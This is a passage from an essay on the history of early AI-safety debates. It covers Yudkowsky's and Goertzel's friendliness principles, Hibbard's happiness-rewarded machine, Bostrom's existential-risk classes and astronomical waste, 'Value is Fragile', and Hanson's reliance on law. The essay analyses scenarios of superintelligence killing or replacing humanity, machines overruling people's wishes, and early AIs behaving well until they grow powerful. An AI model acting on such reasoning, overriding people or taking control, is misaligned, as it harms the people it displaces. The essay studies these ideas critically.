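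An AI could still overrule living people based on what it thought improved versions of them would want. Yudkowsky thought that when one human claims to act for another, the other person should be able to settle the matter by saying "I've heard the argument and I still disagree." He didn't extend this rule to AI, because he thought a machine would hardly be helping Fred, the person in his example, if it granted him a dangerous wish after he ignored its warnings. That is reasonable when Fred is wrong about what is in a box, but it is more troubling when the question is whether he should continue to exist, since he can't check what the AI attributes to his better self.

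People's wishes might also never agree enough for the AI to act. Yudkowsky wanted it to fail visibly and safely in that case, but an AI that has shut down can't protect anyone from AIs built later.

### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel, who had complained in 2000 that some extropians lacked compassion, thought in 2004 that people were putting too much emphasis on friendliness to humans. His own principle, Voluntary Joyous Growth, combined happiness, growth and choice. He included growth, by which he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe, because an AI that maximised happiness alone might turn the universe into a single endless wave of pleasure, with no thought or life left in it. He added choice because an AI that maximised only happiness and growth would have little reason to keep humans, who are far from maximally happy, and could painlessly replace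 them with better minds.

The three goals can conflict, and Goertzel wrote that choice was "not an absolute commandment". When two beings want incompatible things, the AI sides with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth in the universe. If it finds that the matter and energy in human bodies would produce more joy and growth in some other form, it considers whether the humans want to remain human, but a large enough gain can outweigh their wishes.

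One of his reasons for not putting human survival first was technical. He suspected that specific rules such as "Don't kill humans" would disappear as an AI repeatedly rewrote itself, while abstract principles would last. He admitted that nobody could test this until fairly intelligent self-modifying machines existed. Even if he was right, bad principles could last too. By his own account, a lust for power probably would, because it is simple and abstract. And if the AI keeps only the abstract principle, humans are safe only as long as following that principle happens to protect them.

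Goertzel also argued that growth is in harmony with the universe, in which the old gives way to the new when its time has come. Most species have died out, but that is no reason to cause another extinction. His remaining argument, about value, is better. He loved human music, mathematics and families, but thought they mattered most for the joy, growth and freedom they expressed. A legacy of these in the universe would be "a lot more important" to him than whether the human race lasted for millions of years. That is a reasonable view of the distant future, but it doesn't make the lives of people alive today any less important to them.

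Goertzel then described the beauty of what he called the "Tao of Speciecide", in which a species recognises that its time has come and ends itself gracefully. He immediately added that he was being intentionally outrageous, that he had a strong bias in favour of humanity's persistence and that he would never act against his own species. He also required the species to choose its end. But only its individual members can choose, and if even one refused, someone else would be deciding for that person.

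In practice he was cautious. He wanted researchers to experiment with AIs below human level, explain the results to the public and then decide how to proceed. If the dangers looked too great, people could build an AI guardian that would keep the world much as it was and allow only very slow research. If not, they could go ahead with a self-improving machine. He doubted that anyone could guarantee that people could go on living on Earth as before. That left three options: lie about the guarantee, persuade people that the risk was worth taking, or proceed against most people's will. He chose persuasion and hoped to win over the majority, although a majority vote would still expose the minority to the risk.

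Goertzel also considered a principle he called Human Preservationism, which would keep humanity in existence even if every human wanted to become something else. He knew of no serious transhumanist who held it. His impression is not a survey, but he knew the field well, and it suggests that transhumanists who defended human survival were mostly defending people's right to stay human if they wished.

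### Happiness, and machines that learn to recognise it

Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted superintelligent machines to value human happiness. In a 2001 article that Yudkowsky quoted at length, he proposed reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to do whatever earns it a reward. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalised when they weren't. Hibbard described the resulting emotion as "unconditional love for all humans".

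Yudkowsky criticised the proposal in a draft book chapter, and he and Hibbard argued about it on SL4 in June 2006. Yudkowsky said that other researchers had made similar mistakes, but mostly in conversation or in emails, and that people don't expect an email written in thirty minutes to meet the standards of a journal. Because Hibbard published his proposal, anyone who reads only the formal literature will think he was more alone in this view than he was.

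Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. He compared it to a neural network that the US Army supposedly trained to spot camouflaged tanks. In this much-repeated and possibly apocryphal story, the tanks in the training photographs had all appeared in one kind of weather, so the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He argued that a young AI would be unable to make trillions of smiley faces, so its trainers would never get the chance to teach it that these don't count. Once it could make them, the reward it got from them would outweigh the frowns of a few humans.

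Hibbard answered Yudkowsky the next day that this assumed a machine clever enough to rule the world and too stupid to tell a person from a smiley. He had also changed his proposal in 2004. The machine would now go on learning what humans and their happiness are, with agreement from people as its reward. He asked for criticism of a stronger version, which included these conditions:

- The machine counts people who have died as maximally unhappy, so it has no motive to kill the miserable.
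- It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason simply to increase or reduce their number.
- It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness.
- It learns what makes each person happy in the long term.

On 12 June Yudkowsky replied that being able to tell two things apart is different from sorting them as people would like. Suppose trainers mark three human smiles as good and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars as bad. The rules "human smiles are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" both fit all fifteen training examples. A superintelligence can easily see the difference between a person and a smiley, but nothing in the examples makes it care about that difference. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's new version had the same flaw, because tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement.

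Hibbard told Yudkowsky three days later that people constantly rely on shared classifications, and that hardly anyone would classify a smiley as a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if it were rewarded for agreeing with humans. He is surely right that it could learn what people mean by "human". But the machine has to seek agreement from humans before it has finished learning what a human is, so its designers must already have given it a good enough idea of one. Hibbard therefore assumes that they have solved the problem Yudkowsky was describing.

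Yudkowsky showed how such a machine could go wrong but not how likely that was. His own 2004 proposal also requires an AI to identify human beings and interpret what is in their minds, so he needed to solve that problem as much as Hibbard did. Hibbard didn't think anyone could prove that a machine would stay friendly forever, and he thought making this "more likely" was about the best anyone could do.

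If Hibbard's machine worked as he intended, it would have an unusually strong reason to prevent extermination, because killing everybody would put every human at the bottom of its scale. But the scale protects people rather than the species. A machine that averages happiness has no particular reason to ensure another generation of children. Hibbard also expected people to take other physical forms, perhaps as superintelligences, and wanted the machine to keep recognising them as human.

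In his 2004 version, the humans whom the machine currently recognises help teach it who counts as human. If most of them one day become superintelligences, they could teach it a definition that excludes the few who never changed. He did not discuss this outcome.

### A farmer who refuses

In a hypothetical case, a woman who farms a small valley refuses to upload, to let anyone improve her mind, or to move. The AI could fill the valley with computers and run a million happy minds on them. None of the three men discussed such a case, so what follows is inference from their rules.

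Yudkowsky's design of 2001 seems to favour her. She has a wish about her own life, and the million minds have no wishes to weigh against it because they don't exist yet. Her position is weaker if the minds already exist somewhere else and want the valley. Her protection also depends on the AI continuing to believe that its makers were right to care about people's wishes.

Under Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, the AI works out what humanity would want, and her refusal is a small part of the answer. She may be quite safe from eviction, because people who had thought about it would probably strongly oppose evicting anyone for efficiency, if only because they could be next. Her refusal to be changed is less secure, because the AI could conclude that she would welcome the change if she knew more, though his rules on distance would make it less likely to act on that conclusion.

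Goertzel had no numbers for his principle, but he said that its goals needed weighting. Let *H* and *G* be the happiness and growth that the AI would add by taking the valley, *C* the loss of choice, and *a*, *b* and *c* the weights. The AI takes the valley if

*a* × *H* + *b* × *G* > *c* × *C*

A good enough use for the land will satisfy this, whatever the value of *c*. A more capable AI will find better uses, so her protection weakens as the AI improves. Goertzel's best defence is that the universe is big. If the AI can run the million minds just as well on an asteroid, it gains nothing by taking the valley. He thought that a universe with no room to spare might never exist, but wrote that he would advocate growth if one did.

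Hibbard's machine gives weight to the million minds only if it counts them as human. If it doesn't, the new use for the valley has to make existing people happier, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose happiness runs from −1 to 1, and losing the farm takes her from the top of the scale to the bottom. With six billion other people in the average, a gain of one three-billionth of a point for each of them would offset her loss. Extra weight on unhappiness increases the required gain, but it remains tiny unless the weight is enormous. It might also be easier for the machine to make her happy somewhere else, perhaps by changing her, since her refusal matters to the goal only through its effect on her happiness.

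A design can therefore protect humanity while failing to protect this woman. Hibbard's is the clearest example, because it treats the death of everyone as the worst possible result and gives almost no weight to the ruin of one person. An absolute rule against moving people without their consent would save her farm, but it would also let any one person block a project that everyone else needed. Goertzel saw that people's choices would often conflict, which was one of his reasons for refusing to make choice absolute.

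### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel was also trying to build a general AI, and in 2008 the Singularity Institute and his company helped fund an open-source project called OpenCog. He took the title of the institute's director of research, though he directed only OpenCog there. After the institute dropped the project, people influenced by the institute's ideas began telling him on his blog that he was going to kill everyone. One commenter compared building an AI without being completely sure it was safe to committing the Holocaust.

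Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, replied to them. He defined the Scary Idea as the claim that advanced AI is highly likely to end the human race against its will unless its designers can prove beforehand that it is safe. He agreed that AI could wipe humanity out. He denied that anyone had shown this to be likely, and since he had found no clear argument for the claim, he put one together from what its supporters usually said:

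- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans. Goertzel found this plausible but wasn't convinced, because great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other minds.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them. Goertzel thought values were robust, since they had changed throughout history and already took many forms. Yudkowsky had argued the opposite in his essay "Value is Fragile".
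- An AI that reaches a certain level will probably improve itself very quickly in a "hard takeoff", and humans will have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel thought this possible, but very unlikely before a machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual.
- A hard takeoff will probably end badly unless the AI's design is provably friendly. Goertzel had no strong sense of the odds and expected to learn more from experiments.

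His reply on values doesn't address part of the worry. Human values have changed a great deal over the centuries, but the people who held them always had much the same needs and emotions. Those changes don't show that a programmer can copy human values into a machine without leaving out something important.

His objections to requiring proof of safety were more persuasive. A proof applies to a mathematical model of a computer, while a real machine obeys physical laws that people may have misunderstood. Nobody knew how to define "safety" or "friendliness" precisely enough to prove anything about them. He also suspected that any intelligent system with realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable. If he was right, requiring proof amounted to banning advanced AI. He thought that would lead to deaths too, and joked that anyone who held back beneficial AI over speculative fears was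 killing his grandmother.

Goertzel proposed to build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and other early AIs, study their behaviour and develop a theory of machine ethics from the results. Yudkowsky's argument against Hibbard is also a serious objection to this plan. An AI too weak to do much harm may behave well in every experiment and still have a goal that becomes disastrous once it is stronger. Experiments could still show whether goals survive when a machine rewrites itself, which Goertzel and Yudkowsky had mostly intuitions about.

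The post supported humanity's survival more firmly than his 2004 essay had. He wanted everyone to have the chance to become something more than human, nobody to be forced into it, and the "good old fashioned human race" to continue if some people wished to belong to it. He still did not guarantee that humanity would survive, since that would depend on people choosing to remain human.

Luke Muehlhauser, who joined the Singularity Institute in 2011 and became its executive director, took up the argument with Goertzel in early 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012) begins with methods of reasoning, where Muehlhauser trusted probability theory much more than Goertzel did. They also disagreed about whether a goal can be stupid. Goertzel thought a highly intelligent machine was unlikely to remain obsessed with turning every molecule into an image of Mickey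 Mouse, because such a goal was out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser said he didn't know what this meant. He expected the machine to keep its goal, since changing it would lead to fewer Mickey Mouses. Goertzel replied that real minds may not run entirely on explicit goals and might drift away from silly ones. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, but said the institute had none for the possibility of the Mickey Mouse machine either.

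He then described a class he had taught at Rutgers University in 2010. Anna Salamon of the institute told his students that a superhuman AI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. By his account, when he asked why, she said that a mind chosen at random would almost certainly be unfriendly. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human design, and then raise it in human society. She fell back on the argument that any risk of extinction justified great care.

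Goertzel's answer refutes the argument about random minds, but not the worry that designers will try to build a friendly mind and fail. Her second position is much weaker than her first. A small chance of extinction may justify caution, but it can't support the claim that a particular researcher will almost certainly kill everyone if he succeeds.

One reader who commented on the dialogue thought the two sides had different machines in mind. People at the institute imagined a program that pursues a formula literally, while Goertzel imagined something more like a person, which might be expected to behave reasonably. The reader had a good point, but nobody could settle the question by inspecting the machine, because OpenCog was unfinished. Goertzel estimated that perhaps half of its design had been implemented, and he expected the finished system to begin as a sort of childlike idiot savant.

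Goertzel asked the institute to either give up the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser conceded that the view was common at the institute and that nobody had published an argument for it that he found clear and formal enough. He promised to work through the reasoning and write such an argument for whatever he still believed. Goertzel said that if anyone gave him a rational argument that his work would probably destroy humanity, he would stop and do something else.

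## Philosophical papers on what would be lost

The quarrel over the "Scary Idea" was about how likely AI was to kill everyone. How bad that would be depends on what would remain afterwards, which Bostrom had been writing about since 2001. Yudkowsky reached a similar view some years later through different reasoning. Neither thought that a worthwhile future required human minds, but both thought that machines could easily leave the future worthless.

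### A definition that does not mention humans

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. Having a car stolen is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal, because it destroys one people for good. An existential risk is global and terminal. Bostrom defined it as one in which a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

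Bostrom's definition concerns intelligent life from Earth, which need not be human. If everyone uploads and the last human body dies of old age, intelligent life goes on, so by this definition there has been no existential disaster. But survival is not enough, because Bostrom took the potential of intelligent life to include "posthumanity", a society of greatly enhanced beings that people might one day become. If a world government stopped technology for good and kept everybody comfortable, the species would survive, but it would still have suffered an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense. Someone who cares most about the survival of the human species would judge both cases the opposite way.

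The definition's implications are less clear if machines kill everyone and then flourish. The machines would be intelligent and come from Earth, and they might achieve more than humans ever could, so under a literal reading six billion people could be murdered without an existential disaster. Bostrom did not draw that conclusion, and some of his other wording counts against it. He wrote that an existential risk imperils "humankind as a whole", and he described posthumans as beings that *we* might become, a description that fits poorly with machines that killed us.

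Nick Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". A superintelligence could play a part in any of them.

| Class | What happens | How a superintelligence could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Its makers mistakenly give it goals that lead it to kill everyone |
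| Crunch | Human life goes on but never reaches posthumanity | It holds humanity back forever, and is too limited to count as posthuman itself |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but only in a very narrow form | It takes over and carries out faulty goals, or the private goals of its owners |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value | Competition among uploads and machines favours those that waste no effort on such things |

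Bostrom's example of a bang is a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. But a bang requires Earth-originating intelligent life to die out, and it isn't obvious that it has, since the calculator is itself intelligent and from Earth. In a footnote about machines that hold humanity back, Bostrom wrote that such a machine would have to be too limited to count as "some form of posthumanity", since otherwise the outcome would be a shriek. By that reasoning, even a hostile superintelligence can count as posthumanity, and the calculator may be a shriek.

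This ambiguity matters little when the outcome is a disaster either way, but it matters more when the machines flourish. Bostrom admitted that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. His classification therefore doesn't settle whether succession would be bad, which depends on what the successors are like and what is worth wanting.

Many people want to live to see a posthuman world themselves. Bostrom considered the view that a desirable posthuman world would include as many of the people now alive as possible. On that view, even a smooth transition eighty years away would be an existential disaster, because nearly everyone now alive would die before it, and the 150,000 deaths each day would already be part of that disaster. He said this raised a profound problem about value, which he did not try to solve.

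Nick Bostrom's practical advice, which he called Maxipok, was to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He offered it only as a rule of thumb and acknowledged other moral aims, so someone can follow it and still reject a massacre that leaves good successors behind.

Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven kinds of "bang", behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion, and thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. Even so, he wanted superintelligence early, because it could help with the other dangers and people would have to face its own dangers eventually. Yudkowsky had given den Otter much the same reason for haste in 1999.

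*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar for an existential risk far too high, so that planet-wide suffering without extinction falls into a lesser class. Bostrom had written that a risk can be endurable without being acceptable, but the objection has some force. Under his definition, a war that killed nine people in ten would not be an existential disaster if the survivors recovered, whereas a comfortable world without new technology would be one. Bostrom later revised the classification in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

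### Lives per second

If a great civilisation could one day spread through space, every year of waiting wastes resources that it could have used. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed that it has about 10¹³ stars, and that a civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could get 10⁴² computer operations per second out of each. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. The number of simulated people who could live there at once is then

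10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each simulated person lives for about a century, a century's delay in colonizing the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ for every second, by Bostrom's estimate. He also made a more cautious estimate that didn't rely on simulated people. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

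The first estimate is a million billion times the second, so nearly all its value comes from minds running on computers. If such minds felt nothing, that value would disappear. However, Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on these minds, because it requires only that the number be huge.

Numbers like these seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom argued that they favour safety. Let *T* be the number of years for which the resources last, *d* a delay in years and *r* the increase in the probability of reaching the stars at all. The delay loses a fraction *d*/*T* of the total, while the extra safety gains a fraction *r*, so the delay is worthwhile if

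*r* > *d*/*T*

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion years, a one-percentage-point gain in safety is worth a delay of ten million years. People can realistically delay technology by only years or decades, so even a tiny gain in safety outweighs the wait. This is a reason for people eager to enjoy the benefits to accept a delay, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's old fear that waiting would bring on a war, in which case delay would make the future less safe.

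Bostrom mostly wrote of human lives, but his reasoning applies to any lives worth living. In *Astronomical Waste*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2007) summarised Bostrom's paper as a case for preventing "the extinction of intelligent life". He also thought some people overestimate the chance that aliens already occupy most of the universe. If aliens do, human extinction would waste less, because they would use some of the resources humans left behind.

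A utilitarian who only adds up welfare would therefore have little reason to insist on human survivors. Six billion people were alive when Bostrom wrote. By the lower of his two estimates, a delay of less than a thousandth of a second would lose as many lives as killing them all. If machines could fill the supercluster with happy minds one second sooner by killing everybody, total welfare would be higher if they did. Bostrom did not discuss such a trade, and he wrote about what utilitarians ought to do without claiming to be one.

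Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" version of utilitarianism, which reaches almost the opposite conclusion. On this view, people matter, but there is no general reason to create more of them. Extinction is then bad because it shortens the lives of people who already exist, by perhaps forty years each. Bostrom thought this a terrible loss, but comparable in scale to poverty or disease. The loss becomes much larger if some people now alive could survive until humans colonise space and then live for billions of years. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%.

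People who hold this view also have a reason to hurry. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die in a year, or 0.9% of a population of six billion. If each of them loses the same chance of an immensely long life, a year's delay is about as bad as an extra 0.9 percentage points of risk that everyone dies. They would therefore wait little more than a year to reduce that risk by one percentage point, while the other utilitarian would wait ten million years. But they would reject succession by force, however happy the machines might be, because on this view the happiness of minds that don't yet exist cannot make up for the deaths of existing people.

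### Successors that are only efficient

Bostrom's calculations assume that future lives are worth living. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), he described two ways competition could fill the universe with successors whose lives are not worth living.

In the first scenario, people upload and copy themselves. Progress in neuroscience then makes it possible to separate minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload that needs to do its accounts can hire an arithmetic module, and later hire others to put its thoughts into words and make its decisions. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves, as some people grow their own vegetables, gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. Eventually there may be no complete minds left, only vast networks of modules that feel nothing.

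Bostrom compared such networks to corporations and states, which can be very complex but which most people value only for what they do for humans. He imagined a society richer and more technically capable than ours, with nobody in it to benefit. He wrote that this society would lack value because its machines were of the wrong kind, not because machines had replaced biological humans, since it "seems to make no fundamental moral difference" whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

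In his second scenario the successors are conscious but do nothing except work. Humans enjoy jokes, love, sport and conversation because these tastes once helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. The same tastes may be useless to an upload. Uploads can copy themselves almost instantly, so their population could grow faster than any economy until each had barely enough to live on. Then an upload that spent time on music would lose its place to one that spent the time improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

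Some activities that seem useless survive competition. A peacock's tail shows a peahen that its owner is fit enough to carry the burden, and human art and wit may work in a similar way. But Bostrom thought uploads might have no use for sexual display and might be able to hire auditors to inspect their minds, which would prove their worth more efficiently than writing poetry. Displays that take effort or risk can also be worthless in themselves, as when gangs fight for status.

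These scenarios are a serious problem for Moravec, who left it to natural selection which machines would last. Bostrom replied to this kind of thinking by imagining a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that outcome good.

Bostrom wanted readers to stop assuming that evolution leads to better things. He did not predict either scenario, but for his purpose it's enough that nobody can rule them out. The first would be impossible if every system able to manage a complex economy had to be conscious. The second depends on how the workers feel. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warned readers against projecting their own feelings onto an uploaded worker. Most people would be miserable if they had to work constantly and never saw their families again, but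 a mind that competition has shaped for such work might not be.

Bostrom thought that if competition was leading towards such a future, only a "singleton" could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. It might tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that still enjoyed themselves, but a single country that tried this would fall behind its rivals.

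Bostrom didn't expect a free market to be enough to keep happy minds in existence. The more efficient agents might steal from the others, people's values might drift over the ages, and each person might leave others to pay for preserving such minds. But he admitted that a singleton, a single authority at the top of the world order, could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

### "Value is Fragile"

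In Bostrom's scenario, successor minds gradually lose what matters through competition. Yudkowsky was more worried about a single machine with the wrong goal. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claimed that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain "almost nothing of worth". He used "metamorals" to mean, roughly, the standards people use to judge and improve their morals.

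He imagined minds that have almost all human values but lack one:

- A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
- Another mind wants good feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, and it has done neither.
- A third places no value on experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that such a mind was possible, because consciousness still confused him.

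Yudkowsky no longer relied on moral convergence to correct such minds, because they would have no standard for calling any of this a mistake. Humans want novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to give them that desire. A machine that maximises some quantity explores only while exploring helps increase that quantity, then repeats the best option it has found. More intelligence would make it better at this without making it bored. He thought that if human values disappeared from the minds that controlled the future, nothing would bring them back.

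Yudkowsky expected someone to call this bigotry towards other kinds of mind. He replied that he would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings who looked nothing like him, had pleasures he couldn't share and pursued aims he couldn't understand. He expected such a future if things went well. But he pointed out that wanting a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't share that value, and will turn everyone into paperclips, including the strange beings.

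He would accept successors with no human bodies or habits if they had inherited enough of what people care about, so his objection to replacement by such a machine isn't based on loyalty to the species. His argument also counts against some human futures. If people altered their own brains until they were content to replay one experience forever, their human ancestry would not make the result any better.

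However, the argument depends on the reader's theory of value. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would consider the endlessly repeated experience an excellent outcome if it were pleasant enough. Yudkowsky himself thought in 1998 that pleasure was the most plausible candidate for the ultimate good. His examples of the false discovery and the repeated experience work only for readers who want more from life than good feelings, though that probably includes most people.

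The examples also show that one omission could ruin the future, but not that most omissions would. Yudkowsky wrote that some omissions would not ruin it, and said that the full defence of his claim relied on about three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Readers such as Goertzel, who a year later wanted the argument in one place, had some reason to complain.

*On the fragility of values*, a post in reply, distinguishes between leaving a value out and adding a foreign one. A machine that maximises the sum of everything humans value and some unrelated quantity can still produce a good world if satisfying human values takes only a small part of its resources. On this account, values are fairly robust once somebody has specified them completely, and the danger lies in specifying them. One response was that something can be plentiful without being anyone's goal. The modern economy,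 for example, produces a great deal of carbon dioxide, although nobody is trying to maximise it. Happy minds might likewise be a by-product of some other goal, but a machine would need a reason to produce them, and Bostrom's outsourcers no longer had such a reason.

In *Nonsentient Optimizers*, posted on 27 December 2008, a month before *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky suggested building an AI that its makers know is not conscious. He worried that an AI might model people in such detail that the models became people, trapped inside it. He also thought that making a new intelligent species was a grave moral responsibility, which designers would avoid if the AI itself was not a person.

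Yudkowsky now wanted to build an AI that would not be conscious. This is consistent with his horror at a universe run by an unfeeling machine, because the AI in the earlier post would serve a world full of people, while the one in *Value is Fragile* would exist in a world without them. But his AI differs greatly from Moravec's and Minsky's mind children, since a machine without consciousness might not be anyone's child or heir.

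### Hanson's answer

Yudkowsky had debated AI with Hanson at length in late 2008, and Hanson did not accept that a good future required machines with human values. He suggested relying on law instead. In a 2009 passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and mainly needs the locals to respect her property. If the robots kept the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their savings in "whatever weird world they conjure".

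This is a better protection than Moravec's pensions, because Hanson's robots would endanger their own property if they undermined property rights. But the protection lasts only while robots find it hard to make an exception for humans. European settlers in America could respect one another's title to land they had taken from the people living on it, because everyone could tell a settler from a native. Robots could tell a robot from a human even more easily.

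Law also protects against a different loss from the one that worried Yudkowsky. If the robots obeyed it perfectly, the people alive now would keep their lives and savings, but the robots could still legally fill the distant stars with paperclips, because nobody owns those stars. Bostrom had similarly argued that his efficient successors would be disastrous even if they never robbed anyone, because they would use up resources that could have supported happier minds.

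Hanson also had a more general reason for doubting that values must stay the same, because descendants of every kind have always differed from their ancestors. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz describes conversations in which Hanson treated the fear of AI as part of a wider fear of the future and of changing values. A pious farmer of a thousand years ago would find much of modern life wicked or pointless, yet most people alive today don't think their lives are worthless. If every large departure from ancestral values destroyed what was good, the good would have been destroyed many times already. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) returned to the subject after reading a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

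Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than that title suggests. He accepted that values can change for the better, if people judge the change by standards they already have. The farmer's descendants also had brains like his, with much the same capacity for love, grief and boredom, and a machine might have none of these. History therefore shows that values can change a great deal among beings with human brains, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of minds.

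Hanson's objection to controlling the values of future machines is harder to answer. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon, he pointed out that such control requires either that every team building AI agree to use good values or that the first to succeed stop all the others. He doubted that this was feasible and feared the concentration of power needed even to attempt it. Parents teach their children values, he wrote, but people are revolted by children so committed to a teaching that they can no longer question it. He called the policy "value totalitarianism", though he conceded that it deserved consideration.

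The same objection applies to Bostrom's singleton and to Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which would put one machine in charge of the outcome. People who think human values are fragile may accept that drawback, while those who agree with Hanson will worry more about who controls the machine and less about descendants who turn out strange.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A government has to decide whether to build a superintelligence now or wait. If it builds now, everyone dies. The machines that remain will flourish with probability *p* and otherwise be valueless. If it waits, there is a 60% chance that humans and machines will eventually flourish together and a 40% chance that a war will destroy all intelligent life first.

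Three officials score the outcomes differently. The first counts only welfare and gives both flourishing futures 100, because humans would be a tiny share of the minds in either. The second also counts welfare but adds 50 points if humans survive. The third counts flourishing only if the values behind it come from humans. She thinks there is an 80% chance that flourishing machines would have inherited their values from humans, so she gives their future an average score of 80.

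| Outcome | Welfare only | Welfare plus human survival | Human-derived values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing survives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Valueless machines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flourishing machines only | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Humans with machines | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Builds now if *p* is above | 60% | 90% | 75% |

Each official's threshold is 0.6 times their score for humans with machines, divided by their score for flourishing machines only. The second official's threshold, for example, is 0.6 × 150 ÷ 100, or 90%. If he added more than about 67 points for human survival, his threshold would pass 100% and he would never take the gamble. If waiting had a 90% chance of success instead of 60%, only the official who counts welfare alone would ever take the gamble, and he would need *p* to be above 90%.

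Yudkowsky in 2009 would probably have rated flourishing machines close to 100, because he thought almost nothing could flourish without inheriting human values. His threshold would therefore be about the same as the first official's. He would still have refused to build, because he thought *p* would be tiny unless the designers deliberately passed those values on. So two people can agree about what each outcome is worth and still disagree about whether to take the gamble.

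None of these scores includes a rule against killing people to get a better result. Someone who accepts such a rule would refuse even if *p* were 100%.

The first official is the most willing to gamble, but by Bostrom's reasoning he should also be the most patient. If another century of preparation would raise the chance of success from 60% to 61%, he should wait, because he would lose only a hundred years out of a billion. He should keep waiting for as long as preparation makes the future even slightly safer.

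## Recollections and reported conversations

In 1999 Yudkowsky was ready to create a superintelligence on what he called a coin flip. By 2009 he thought a future without values inherited from humans would be almost worthless. He described how he had changed his mind in a series of posts in September 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he and Hanson both wrote. The posts were lessons in reasoning that used his own past as an example of a clever person going wrong. He called his earlier selves "Eliezer1997", "Eliezer2000" and so on, as if they were other people.

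### The story he told in 2008

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at nine. The book defended technology against predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He grew up suspecting that anyone who said technology has risks as well as benefits wanted to regulate it out of existence. His confidence first weakened, he thought, in 1997 or 1998, when other enthusiasts claimed that defence against nanotechnological weapons would be easy. When some proposed walls of diamond, he answered that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon. During the argument he realised that all intelligent life from Earth might die out. Until then he had thought that only individual lives were at stake. He still planned to build AI as fast as possible, but now his reason was to have it before nanotechnology was developed.

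In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky reconstructed his old argument that the possibility that life is meaningless cancels out of every decision. He recalled using it against people who said that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Either wiping out humanity was right, in which case nobody should object, or nothing was right, in which case building the machine was no worse than not building it. By 2008 he thought he had unknowingly assumed that a reason that would compel any mind is the same thing that people mean by "right".

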